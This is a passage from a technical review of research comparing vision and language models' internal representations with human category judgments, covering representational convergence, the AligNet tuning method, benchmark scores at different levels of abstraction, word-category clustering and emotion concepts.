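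In the earlier example, people sort eight items into {a,b,c,d} and {e,f,g,h}, and a model sorts them into four pairs. Each pair falls within one human category, so $I(P;M)$ is 1 bit. $H(M)$ is 2 bits and $E$ is 0.43, which gives an AMI of 0.36. But if the researcher cuts the model's tree at two clusters, because people have two categories, the pairs merge into the human categories and the AMI becomes 1. A model that does not distinguish among a, b, c and d also scores 1. Fixing the number of clusters at the human number therefore removes the difference in granularity that the researcher might want to find.

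Cutting the tree at every possible number of clusters is better, but the number that scores highest still depends on the human list. The same model would score best at four clusters if people had sorted the items into pairs. Evidence that one level stands out in the model has to come from the tree, for example from a large jump in distance between successive merges. It also helps to report $H(M\mid P)$ and $H(P\mid M)$ separately at each cut, as with the variation of information.

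### Do models converge on one representation?

A dispute about whether different models come to share one representation shows how much measurement choices matter. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations approach a single representation of reality, whether they learn from images or text. If that representation included fine structure, models would come to draw the same fine distinctions. The studies compare models with each other rather than with people, but the measurement problems are the same.

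The main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each image, the researchers found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this with two models in *Back into Plato's Cave* and found an overlap of 0.135, or between one and two neighbours in ten, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. In the original study, more capable language models overlapped more with vision models.

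In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact. Some similarity scores rise by chance when vectors have many dimensions and there are few items to compare. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, that score is the highest of 768. Larger models tend to have more layers, so their highest score is chosen from more comparisons.

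To calibrate the similarity score, researchers shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles, they treat the score that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed as the new zero. If that threshold is 0.25, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.07, because it is a fifteenth of the way from 0.25 to 1.

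This correction weakened the evidence from centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares all pairwise similarities, much as RSA compares all distances. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are near each other, but not about how far apart they are.

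How local those neighbourhoods are depends on the size of the set. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the set, and neighbours in a set that small may share only a general subject. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items, the overlap between images and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With that many candidates, a vision model's nearest match for a car might be another car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. The overlap between images and text also held steady when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the set. So the agreement that remained after the February correction was largely about broad kinds of thing.

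*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied in September that the February study had changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the researchers used a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Models' agreement on these links also rose with ability. When the researchers required the distances to match as well, both the local and the global measure dropped sharply. At a setting where a 10% difference in distance reduces a link's credit by about 60%, the local measure kept 39% of its value and the global one 35%. The rise with ability also weakened as the requirement became stricter. On this account, models agree on which items are related, both locally and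 globally, but much less on the exact distances between them.

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) questioned how global that measure is in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The measure therefore mostly repeats a local comparison, using one neighbour instead of ten.

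Shi and colleagues also showed that the February correction can create or remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. That family had only three models, so the exact figures mean little. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance instead of choosing the best one, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. The way the vectors were scaled beforehand also mattered, and changed the correlation in one family from 0.70 to −1.00. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall distances.

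Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in neighbour overlap on larger sets at least partly to the change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set. This disagrees with Koepke and colleagues less than it seems to, because a larger set tests finer distinctions. In their own experiments, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, while overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed. Since a finer scale does not by itself make models disagree, vision and language models seem to differ in their fine distinctions.

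### What a study needs to report

To show that a model's categories are finer or coarser than people's, researchers need several items at each level they compare. For example, testing whether a model separates dog breeds as people do requires photographs of several breeds and human judgments of which of three dogs is the odd one out. Judgments about two dogs and a spoon don't show how people separate breeds.

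Agreement within categories and agreement between them need separate scores, each with its own ceiling. Koepke and colleagues scored image and text models this way on 1,000 classes of photographs. Within classes, agreement reached 77–85% of the level found between two vision models. Between classes, it was about 84% of the lowest score for two vision models. For all pairs together, it was only 51–58%. These figures support the view that the models differ mainly in fine structure less strongly than the shrinking neighbour overlap does. They also show that an overall score can understate agreement at both levels, whereas in the six-object example the overall score overstated agreement.

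The sizes of the distances matter as well as their order. If a model merges the members of a category, distances within the category are tiny compared with those between categories. The two kinds of distance are closer in size if the model splits the members. Their ratio depends on how researchers compute distance, so it is informative only when compared with the same ratio for people and for other models.

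Researchers should give results for a range of neighbourhood sizes or numbers of clusters, and explain how they chose the layer. Mehta and Bonner chose a layer using 370 objects and scored it on the other 1,484, which prevents a layer that did well by chance on the first set from inflating the result. If a study reports the best score from many layers, its chance baseline must also be the best score across those layers.

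Where people disagree about a distinction, the study should also give the model's agreement with individuals, not only with their average.

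## Vision models and human groupings of objects

In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many vision models with people on odd-one-out tasks. They found that a model's size and architecture made little difference to how well it matched people's choices. Its training data and training objective mattered much more.

Most of the models in later comparisons learned in one of three ways. Supervised classifiers learn to predict labels people have given to photographs, usually the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Self-supervised models learn from photographs alone, for example by recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. Image-text models, such as CLIP, learn which caption goes with which photograph.

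The usual way of training a classifier does little to reward it for learning how its classes relate to each other. The penalty depends only on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the photograph shows a poodle, the penalty is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to "collie" or to "lorry". A classifier can therefore learn to separate 1,000 kinds of thing without grouping them as people do.

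### A test at three levels

The THINGS choices rarely compare things of the same kind, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments at three levels in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Their test, Levels, has broad sets that show three different kinds of thing, such as a dog, a chair and a trumpet, fine sets that show three photographs of the same kind, and boundary sets that show two photographs of one kind and one of another.

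The photographs came from ImageNet, which has many dogs and birds. To stop these from dominating, the researchers combined ImageNet's classes into 717 groups, with all the dog breeds in one, and sampled evenly from the groups. The final data came from 473 people, and five people judged each set. A model's choice is the photograph left over after pairing the two with the most similar vectors, and its score is the share of sets on which its choice matches that of the majority of the five people. The human score is how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four.

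| | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven vision models, lowest to highest | 35–57% | 41–63% | 70–94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 59% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| One person compared with the others | 62% | 66% | 89% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The largest ImageNet classifier scored 94% on boundary sets but only 35% on broad ones, barely better than guessing. It could match two photographs of the same kind of object, but its distances between different kinds were almost unrelated to people's judgments.

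Muttenthaler and colleagues describe vision models in general as good at local similarity and poor at global similarity. Their scores only partly support this, since the seven models averaged 17 points below the human figure on broad sets and 14 points below it on fine ones. The description best fits DINOv1, a self-supervised model that came within three points of people on fine sets and fell ten points short on broad ones.

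The two Gemini models, which handle both text and images, received the three photographs one after another and answered a written question. Their scores come from these answers, while the seven vision models' scores come from their vectors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was within one point of the human score on broad and boundary sets and within five points on fine sets.

The test does not measure whether a model separates classes within a group, such as dog breeds, as people do. Tanaka and Taylor's dog experts and novices differed at this level. For each set, the researchers picked one ImageNet class from a group and took all of that group's photographs from it. A fine set of dogs therefore shows three dogs of the same breed, and a boundary set never puts two poodles beside a collie.

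### Tuning models on human judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tried to give models the structure that the broad sets showed they lacked. Training a model directly on the THINGS choices, which cover only 1,854 photographs, almost always made it worse at learning ImageNet classes from single examples. Their method, AligNet, instead uses one model to imitate people and then to judge many more photographs.

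The imitator, called the teacher, is a large image-text model named SigLIP. The researchers kept the network itself fixed and adjusted its output vectors with one linear transformation, $x' = Wx + b$. For any three photographs $i$, $j$ and $k$, they converted the similarities $S$ between the adjusted vectors into the probability that each pair is the most similar one:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

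If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The researchers fitted $W$ and $b$ to bring these probabilities close to the estimated share of people who would choose each pair. The teacher learned where people are divided as well as what they usually answer. A penalty kept $W$ close to a simple rescaling, so that photographs would mostly keep their nearest neighbours. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%, and the researchers estimated the noise ceiling at 67%.

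Next they ran 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the adjusted teacher and clustered the resulting vectors. They drew ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set. Finally, they trained other models, called students, to produce the same probabilities, a method known as distillation. A second penalty kept each student's weights close to their original values.

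A student might improve just by copying a stronger model, so the researchers also distilled a version of the teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgments. The table averages the scores of the seven vision models. Its last two rows use older similarity ratings by Joshua Peterson and colleagues, who asked people to rate pairs of photographs drawn either from many categories or from a single one, such as animals or fruit.

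| Test | Original | Copying the unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, broad | 44% | 55% | 67% |
| Levels, fine | 52% | 58% | 61% |
| Levels, boundary | 87% | 91% | 94% |
| Ratings across categories (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Ratings within one category (correlation) | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The adjustment to human judgments accounts for more than half of the improvement across categories but only about a third of the improvement within them. This is to be expected, because the THINGS choices rarely compare three objects from one category. The small average gain within categories is also uneven, as AligNet helped with animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables.

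On broad sets, the tuned models scored between 66% and 69%, above the human figure of 62%. They had become better than a typical person at predicting the most popular answer, which is different from answering as any one person does. Tuning also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's hesitation. The researchers compared how evenly a model's probabilities were spread over the three pairs with how long people took to answer. On broad sets, the correlation was at most 0.18 before tuning and about 0.5 after.

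The researchers also measured how far pairs of photographs had moved relative to each other. The next table gives the results for one ImageNet classifier, in standard deviations of all the changes. A negative number means that the pair moved closer together compared with other pairs.

| Pair of photographs | AligNet | Copying the unadjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Same subordinate category | −1.73 | +1.78 |
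| Same basic-level category | −1.51 | +1.45 |
| Same superordinate category | −0.75 | −0.83 |
| Different superordinate categories | +0.40 | −0.10 |

Before tuning, this classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. AligNet moved the lizards towards other animals. It also drew different dog breeds together almost as strongly as photographs of a single breed. At these lower category levels, copying the unadjusted teacher instead pushed photographs of the same kind apart, apparently because they differed in colour and style.

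To see which of these changes people would agree with, the researchers looked within single ImageNet classes for pairs of images that one version of the classifier placed close together and the other placed far apart. They took the 200 strongest disagreements, half in each direction, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were in content. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the AligNet version placed close together. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with that version's similarities and at −0.12 with the other version's. The difference was this large partly because the pairs were extreme cases and participants were instructed to ignore superficial visual features.

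### Training on a few broad classes

AligNet gets its broad structure from human judgments. Mehta and Bonner got closer agreement with people without using such judgments, by training networks on very broad classes. Besides the eight-class labels already described, they made labels with 2, 4, 16, 32 and 64 classes by splitting the photographs along fewer or more directions. They trained networks from scratch on each set of labels and compared them with networks trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Each comparison kept the photographs, architecture and training procedure the same and changed only the labels.

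The eight-class network, whose labels came from CLIP, agreed with the THINGS data more closely than every ready-made model tested, including recent versions of CLIP and DINO trained on far more data. The comparison did not include AligNet models, so it does not show that broad labels work better than tuning on human judgments. Three more modern architectures also matched or exceeded their 1,000-class versions when trained on broad classes.

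Networks trained on broad labels for only 10,000 photographs agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on a hundred times as many. An eight-way label gives the network at most three bits of information per photograph, but the three distinctions behind the labels came from CLIP, which had already learned them from a huge number of captions. CLIP's strongest direction separates natural things from manufactured ones, much as people do.

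In one control, Mehta and Bonner made the classes from the raw pixels of the photographs, which mainly reflect brightness and colour layout. Networks trained on these classes matched recordings from higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did. Using only a few classes is therefore not enough; they also have to follow meaningful distinctions.

The researchers also defined eight classes by hand rather than with a neural network, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, fits in a hand, and belongs indoors or outdoors. A network trained on these classes matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network did, but slightly worse than the network trained on CLIP's eight classes. Networks trained on classes from the upper levels of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, beat the 1,000-class network only when there were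 ten or more classes.

Another control tested whether the 1,000-class network already contained the same broad arrangement along with finer detail. If so, reducing its vectors to their few strongest directions should have closed the gap. The gap remained, so training on broad classes had produced a different arrangement.

None of these analyses looks only at pairs of objects from the same category. Mehta and Bonner report separate averages for animals, food and other categories, and the eight-class network did better in all ten. But these averages come from the row-by-row scores discussed earlier, which mostly reflect distances between categories. The existing data would allow a stricter test, since the 205 living things form 20,910 pairs. However, if the sets were random, only about 6,000 of the 4.7 million human choices would have compared three living things, so the human distances for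 these pairs are less direct evidence. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising things at a fine level must require more than a handful of broad distinctions.

Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that training on more classes makes a model more human-like. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on Ecoset, a similar-sized collection with 565 classes chosen to reflect what people encounter. They conclude that the Ecoset networks did worse on most of the Levels tests, probably because they had fewer classes. In their scores, however, the Ecoset version did better on broad sets for three of four architectures, and the ImageNet version did better on boundary sets for three of four. This is consistent with Mehta and Bonner's finding that fewer classes can help with broad relations, but the evidence is weak because the two collections also contain different photographs,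 and Levels uses ImageNet's.

In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) improved agreement at all three levels, also without human judgments. They used thousands of narrower concepts instead of a few broad classes. They found these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations, in this case CLIP's, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Typical entries responded to small animals or to things made of fabric. A new model then received short sequences of photographs and had to infer from feedback which concept applied. Because one photograph can fit many of these concepts, the model could not rely on one fixed way of sorting them.

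The researchers kept only the linear transformation this model had learned for photograph vectors, applied it to the vectors of four existing vision models, and compared the results with Levels. The transformed vectors predicted people's choices better in 11 of 12 comparisons, all except CLIP on sets from a single class. Tasks based on textures and object parts generally helped less than those based on more abstract concepts. A model that learned the same concepts without having to work out which one applied usually did worse, although it was competitive on single-class sets for two of the four vision models. Fine human-like structure may therefore depend less than broad structure on having to work out which concept applies.

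### Matching individual objects

The evidence so far suggests that many models distinguish kinds of objects well but poorly represent how those kinds relate to each other. Takahashi and colleagues seem to find the reverse for self-supervised models, which formed broad human-like clusters but did not match people on individual objects. Their study used Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, which matches objects using only the distances between them.

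The best CLIP models matched about 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly, and one reached 26%. When they were wrong, they often matched an object to a similar one. Some supervised classifiers matched about 10%. SimCLR, a self-supervised model, matched none, although its RSA correlation with people was about 0.4, similar to that of the supervised classifiers.

Takahashi and colleagues attribute the difference to language, which CLIP learns from captions and classifiers learn from labels. In their tests, some versions of SimCLR went from chance to around 10% after further training on ImageNet labels. SimCLR had already learned from the same photographs, so the labels are the likely cause. More photographs do not seem to substitute for labels, because a self-supervised model trained on a billion of them reached only 1.5%, even with its most accurate matching. However, many of the models trained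 with labels or captions also stayed near chance unless the researchers picked their most accurate matching.

The best CLIP models linked about half of the objects to something in the right broad category, compared with about 15% by chance. SimCLR was at chance in its best-fitting matching and reached about 25% in its most accurate one. It did better when the researchers clustered each model's vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories, scoring about as well as the supervised classifiers. Evidently, a model can keep animals together and vehicles together while arranging the clusters, and the objects within them, differently from people.

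### Which level do models lose?

Much of the conflict arises because the studies use "fine" and "broad" differently. Levels treats a model's comparison of a dog, a cat and a spoon as broad, because the photographs show three different kinds of thing. Takahashi and colleagues count the distances between these objects towards the fine score, because the distances help to identify each object. The fine sets in Levels compare three photographs of one kind of thing, and THINGS has no human choices of that sort. The table sets out the levels in each study.

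| Comparison | Levels | Takahashi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Three photographs of one breed of dog | Fine | Not tested |
| A poodle and a collie | Not tested | Not tested |
| A dog, a cat and a spoon | Broad | Fine |
| Animals as a group and vehicles as a group | Not scored separately | Broad |

On this reading, both studies find that models tend to differ from people at the level between specific kinds of object and broad categories. The models recognise that two photographs show the same kind of thing, and their vectors form rough clusters for broad categories such as animals or food, but the distances between kinds often differ from people's. Mehta and Bonner's result fits this, since separating the broad clusters more sharply is enough to raise an overall similarity score.

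The results still conflict on whether learning from labels helps. On the broad sets in Levels, two self-supervised models, DINOv1 and DINOv2, scored 52% and 57%, while three ImageNet classifiers scored 35–40%. In the object-matching study, learning from labels was an advantage. The choice of models may explain the conflict, because Takahashi and colleagues did not test DINO, and self-supervised models vary widely. For example, one that learns to fill in missing parts of photographs had an RSA correlation of about 0.1 with people, compared with 0.4 for SimCLR.

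The studies also measure similarity differently. Takahashi and colleagues compared the angles between vectors, whereas Muttenthaler and colleagues used dot products for odd-one-out choices, which also depend on the vectors' lengths. A classifier with human-like angles could do badly on the odd-one-out test if some of its vectors are much longer than others. Running the same models through both tests with the same measure of similarity would show how much each difference matters.

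### Appearance and meaning

In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) investigated which qualities of objects a model responds to when it groups them, which agreement scores do not show. They treated VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, as a participant and generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from its vectors. Then they described each object by a short list of numbers that predicted these choices, as Hebart and colleagues had done for people. The list had 70 numbers, or dimensions, for the network and 68 for people.

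Raters looked at the highest-scoring photographs for each dimension without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They judged whether the photographs shared a visual quality, such as being round or green, a semantic one, such as being food, or a mixture of both. People's dimensions were mostly semantic. Visual and mixed dimensions made up a larger share in VGG-16 and four other networks. The visual bias was weaker in CLIP, one of these networks, but learning from captions had not removed it.

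Some of the network's dimensions looked the same as human ones until the researchers compared them object by object. One seemed to be about animals, but some animals scored low on it and cages and wire mesh scored high, so its category only partly overlaps with the human one. Common methods for interpreting networks had suggested closer agreement. When the researchers generated images to score highly on a dimension, or highlighted the parts of a photograph that influenced it, the results usually fitted the label people had given the dimension.

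The difference between people and networks may partly reflect the task. As Takahashi and colleagues point out, three photographs of different objects prompt people to compare what the objects are. People may rely more on appearance when they simply recognise something. These results therefore show that networks give appearance more weight than people do in similarity judgments, but not that human vision in general is more semantic.

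### Similarity depends on context

All the comparisons so far give each photograph one fixed position in a model's space, but people's judgments are more flexible. Someone choosing the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart could pair the dog with the cart because both photographs contain animals, or the canoe with the cart because both are vehicles. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added a fourth photograph as context. When it showed a deer, the human choice of odd one out was the canoe, but a model that did not use the context selected the dog.

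Their method uses the context photograph $c$ to decide which directions in the model's space should count most. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors of two photographs, scaled to equal length, the similarity is

$$s_{ij\mid c}=x_i^\top B_c^\top B_c\,x_j$$

A small network learns to produce the matrix $B_c$ from the context photograph. In a simplified example, each vector has one number for animals and one for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.7, 0.7). Without context, the cart has a similarity of 0.7 to both the dog and the canoe. If a photograph of a deer doubles the weight of the animal number and halves that of the vehicle number, the cart's similarity becomes 1.4 to the dog and 0.35 to the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out. A photograph of a lorry could instead make the dog the odd one out.

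The researchers tested the method on more than 100,000 human trials that the models had not seen in training. DINOv2 agreed with people on 54% of the choices before any adjustment, 59% after a fixed adjustment and 66% when it could use the context. Its AligNet version scored 58%, 60% and 69% in the same conditions. Across all the models tested, context added 7 to 10 points beyond a fixed adjustment, so it still helped after tuning on average human judgments.

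The way the researchers built the data may exaggerate this gain. In the original experiment, people saw a central photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers combined these two with one of the rejected photographs, which they counted as the odd one out. The right answer therefore depends on the central photograph, and the two chosen photographs might resemble it in different ways and have little in common with each other. The study compares the method only with models that ignore the central photograph. A model that picked the photograph least like the central one would be a harder baseline to beat.

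Context also complicates claims about how finely a model groups objects. People may group dogs and horses together in the context of a deer but separate them in the context of a stable. A model with fixed distances between objects can match only a compromise between these groupings, even if its vectors contain the information needed for both.

### What human-like grouping gains and what it may remove

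A more human-like arrangement helps a model generalise in ways that people expect. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with one-shot learning, training a simple classifier on the model's vectors with one labelled photograph per class. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 model-dataset combinations and nearly tripled DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds. But most of the improvement also appeared in student models trained to copy the unadjusted teacher. The human judgments added a small further gain that was fairly consistent across datasets.

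In one set of tests on broad categories, a classifier learned the category "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. AligNet improved every model's performance on this kind of task, as expected if it moves the breeds closer together in the model's representation. It also raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 percentage points on a collection of photographs that people recognise but models often get wrong. However, the SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic drawings.

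Bringing breeds closer together can make them harder to separate. Fitting a linear transformation directly to a model, without the rest of the AligNet procedure, can cause this kind of loss. The smallest ImageNet classifier improved from 40% to 46% on the broad sets in Levels, but fell from 51% to 43% on fine sets and from 92% to 85% on boundary sets. The full procedure avoided these losses. No student did worse on fine sets after AligNet, and DINOv1, which started with the highest score, stayed at 63%.

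The students may have kept their fine distinctions because they had learned them before tuning. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the teacher's similarity judgments alone. It did about as well as the other students on the THINGS choices and on several of the tests with unfamiliar breeds and subtypes. But after learning ImageNet's 1,000 classes from one example each, it was right only about 27% of the time, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Learning human-like broad groupings evidently does not teach a model the finer distinctions, so it has to learn those from other training.

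Every one-shot test used categories that people had already named, such as species of bird, models of car or types of land use, so the tests cannot detect the loss of a useful distinction that people have not named. For example, a model that examines tissue samples might separate two textures that doctors group together, and one of them might later turn out to predict a worse disease. Tuning the model on doctors' similarity judgments could remove that separation while its accuracy on every existing diagnosis stayed the same or improved. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable in a technical system, though they are mainly concerned with flaws in human judgment.

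Developers can look for such losses because the original model is still available after tuning. They can group the same photographs using the original and tuned vectors, list the original groups that have merged, and test whether the members of each merged group differ in an outcome not used in the tuning, such as how patients fared. If the members differ, developers can use the original vectors for that task and the tuned ones where people need to predict or understand the model's groupings.

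## Language models and human word categories

Researchers can study a language model's word categories through its answers or its vectors. They can ask it to name a tree, or check whether its vector for "oak" lies closer to the one for "tree" than to the one for "furniture". With both methods, models tend to agree with people more on broad categories and clear cases than on finer distinctions. Many models' vectors barely reflect how typical an example is of its category, although their answers strongly favour certain examples.

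### Clusters and typicality in word vectors

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s. The ratings, two sets by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds, furniture and fruit. Most of the models were decoders, such as the Llama and Qwen families, which predict the next word. A few were encoders such as BERT, which learned by filling in missing words. The study also included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The researchers could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the models' vectors. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

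They recorded each word's vector at the model's input, before context affects it, and at every later layer, using sentences such as "This is a chair." They then grouped the vectors with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster. They set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories, which hides any difference in granularity, and scored the match between the groupings with adjusted mutual information (1 for identical groupings, 0 for chance).

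At the models' best layers, the score was about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Models' vectors therefore reflect broad categories such as birds and furniture, though imperfectly, and in English larger models were no better at this. The scores for input vectors are less clear, because the main text gives an average of 0.45, but a table in the appendix has no score above 0.29 and puts most Llama models close to zero.

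Agreement within categories was much weaker. The researchers measured how similar each item's vector was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated the results with people's typicality ratings. With input vectors, most decoders' correlations were below 0.2. BERT-large's were 0.25 to 0.38, depending on the set of ratings, and Word2Vec's were 0.35 to 0.44. At the layer that gave the best clusters, BERT-large's correlations fell to between −0.12 and 0.15.

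The decoders' scores are low even compared with one person's. Rosch's group averages were so stable that a typical student's ratings must have correlated with them at about 0.5 or more. But part of the shortfall may come from the measure, because the similarity of two word vectors can depend on many things besides typicality. For the later layers, the researchers also put the category names into the same test sentence as the items, which produces odd sentences such as "This is a furniture."

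### Do models compress more efficiently than people?

Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning more efficiently than people, whose categories are less compact but preserve more nuance. To compare the two, they score any grouping $C$ of the items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is complexity, the number of bits that an item's group gives you about which item it is. The second is distortion, the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre $\bar e_c$ of its group. A lower total is better, and the researchers set β to 1. The information bottleneck account of colour words also includes complexity, but weighs it against how well a listener can work out the speaker's meaning rather than how tightly the vectors cluster.

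Suppose a model's vectors each have one number, which reflects where an animal spends its time. The robin is at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the seal at 5. People pair the robin with the penguin as birds, and the bat with the seal as mammals. With two clusters, k-means pairs the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal. Each animal is then 0.5 from the centre of its pair, so the distortion is 0.25. In the human pairs, each animal is 2 from the centre, so the distortion is 4. The last column gives the totals if the positions come from people instead, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 4 and the seal at 5.

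| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion, model's positions | Total, model's positions | Total, people's positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Robin and bat, penguin and seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Robin and penguin, bat and seal | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Shani and colleagues found that k-means clusters had lower totals than human categories at every number of clusters tested. The human categories also had higher entropy, which the researchers interpret as greater internal diversity. They suggest that people give up some efficiency in return for flexible reasoning.

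The study puts human categories at a disadvantage because it measures distortion in the model's own space, which is what k-means minimizes. For a given number of groups, the best possible k-means solution has the lowest distortion of any grouping, so human categories can match it but not improve on it. They also cannot make up the difference through lower complexity. Complexity is highest when groups are equal in size, and the ten categories in Rosch's 1975 ratings were nearly equal, so ten k-means clusters would have about the same complexity or less. The human categories in that set were therefore almost certain to score worse, whether or not people are less efficient than models.

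In the example, using people's positions reverses the result. The study could not make this comparison because its human data include category membership and typicality ratings but no distances between pairs of items. The appendices test other factors that could have affected the results, including the wording of the sentence, the starting points for k-means, the language, the words' multiple meanings and the value of β, but they do not score human categories in a space based on human judgments. This objection follows from the formula and does not show that people are more efficient, only that the study cannot settle the question.

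The total also adds bits to squared distances, so the best grouping depends on the scale of the vectors. Dividing every position in the example by ten makes it best to put all four animals in one group.

A fairer test compares people and models against the same outside standard. Imel and Zaslavsky, in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, did this with colour names, using the information bottleneck. When models repeatedly learned and passed on colour-naming systems that were random at first, the systems became more efficient, as they do with people. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of near-optimal systems found in human languages. Other leading models settled on low-complexity systems, which make fewer distinctions than people do and whose words carry less information about the intended colour.

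*Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* also finds that training produces nearly optimal compression, but for predicting text. A model can compress information very efficiently for that purpose without having more efficient word categories than people.

### Emotion concepts

A model can use the same category names as people and still treat the members of each category as more alike than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tested this with 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each asked the reader to imagine a recent everyday event and named the emotion they had felt. Seventy-two people in the United States each rated about 30 scenarios on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered the same questions.

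Each scenario's 17 ratings place it as a point in 17-dimensional space, so each emotion is a cloud of about 18 points. To measure the variation within an emotion, the researchers repeatedly split its cloud into two random halves and calculated how far the points in one half would have to move to match the other. They used the same distance to compare the clouds of different emotions. In all eight models' ratings, scenarios about the same emotion were closer together than in people's ratings, and different emotions were further apart.

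The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the ratings, and it did much better with the models' ratings than with people's. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models', while guessing would score about 0.07. When it had to distinguish only two emotions, its accuracy was 76% with people's ratings and 94–97% with the models'. Pairs of emotions differed mainly on three or four of the 17 scales in the models' ratings, compared with about nine in people's.

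Some of the human variation comes from combining different people. Each scenario's ratings average the answers of about four people, who often disagreed, and each person rated only about two scenarios per emotion. The study therefore cannot show how much guilt varies from case to case for any one person. The paper reports that its results hold after controls for sampling noise. People's individual tendencies were also fairly consistent between the two halves of their scenarios (correlation of 0.66), so carelessness alone does not explain their disagreement.

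Models agreed with each other about an emotion more closely than random groups of people did. Leaving the emotion's name out of the scenario made the models less categorical, but they were still more categorical than people. Telling them to answer as people of different nationalities had almost no effect. Giving them personality traits such as neuroticism increased the variation within emotions, but the traits that increased it most also moved the ratings away from typical human ones.

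The pattern seems to begin early in training. OLMo 3, an open model, has published versions from several training stages. After the first stage, the variation within emotions was already lower than people's, but different emotions were not yet unusually far apart. They moved apart mostly during a later stage that used a lot of reasoning material, and little changed in the final stages.

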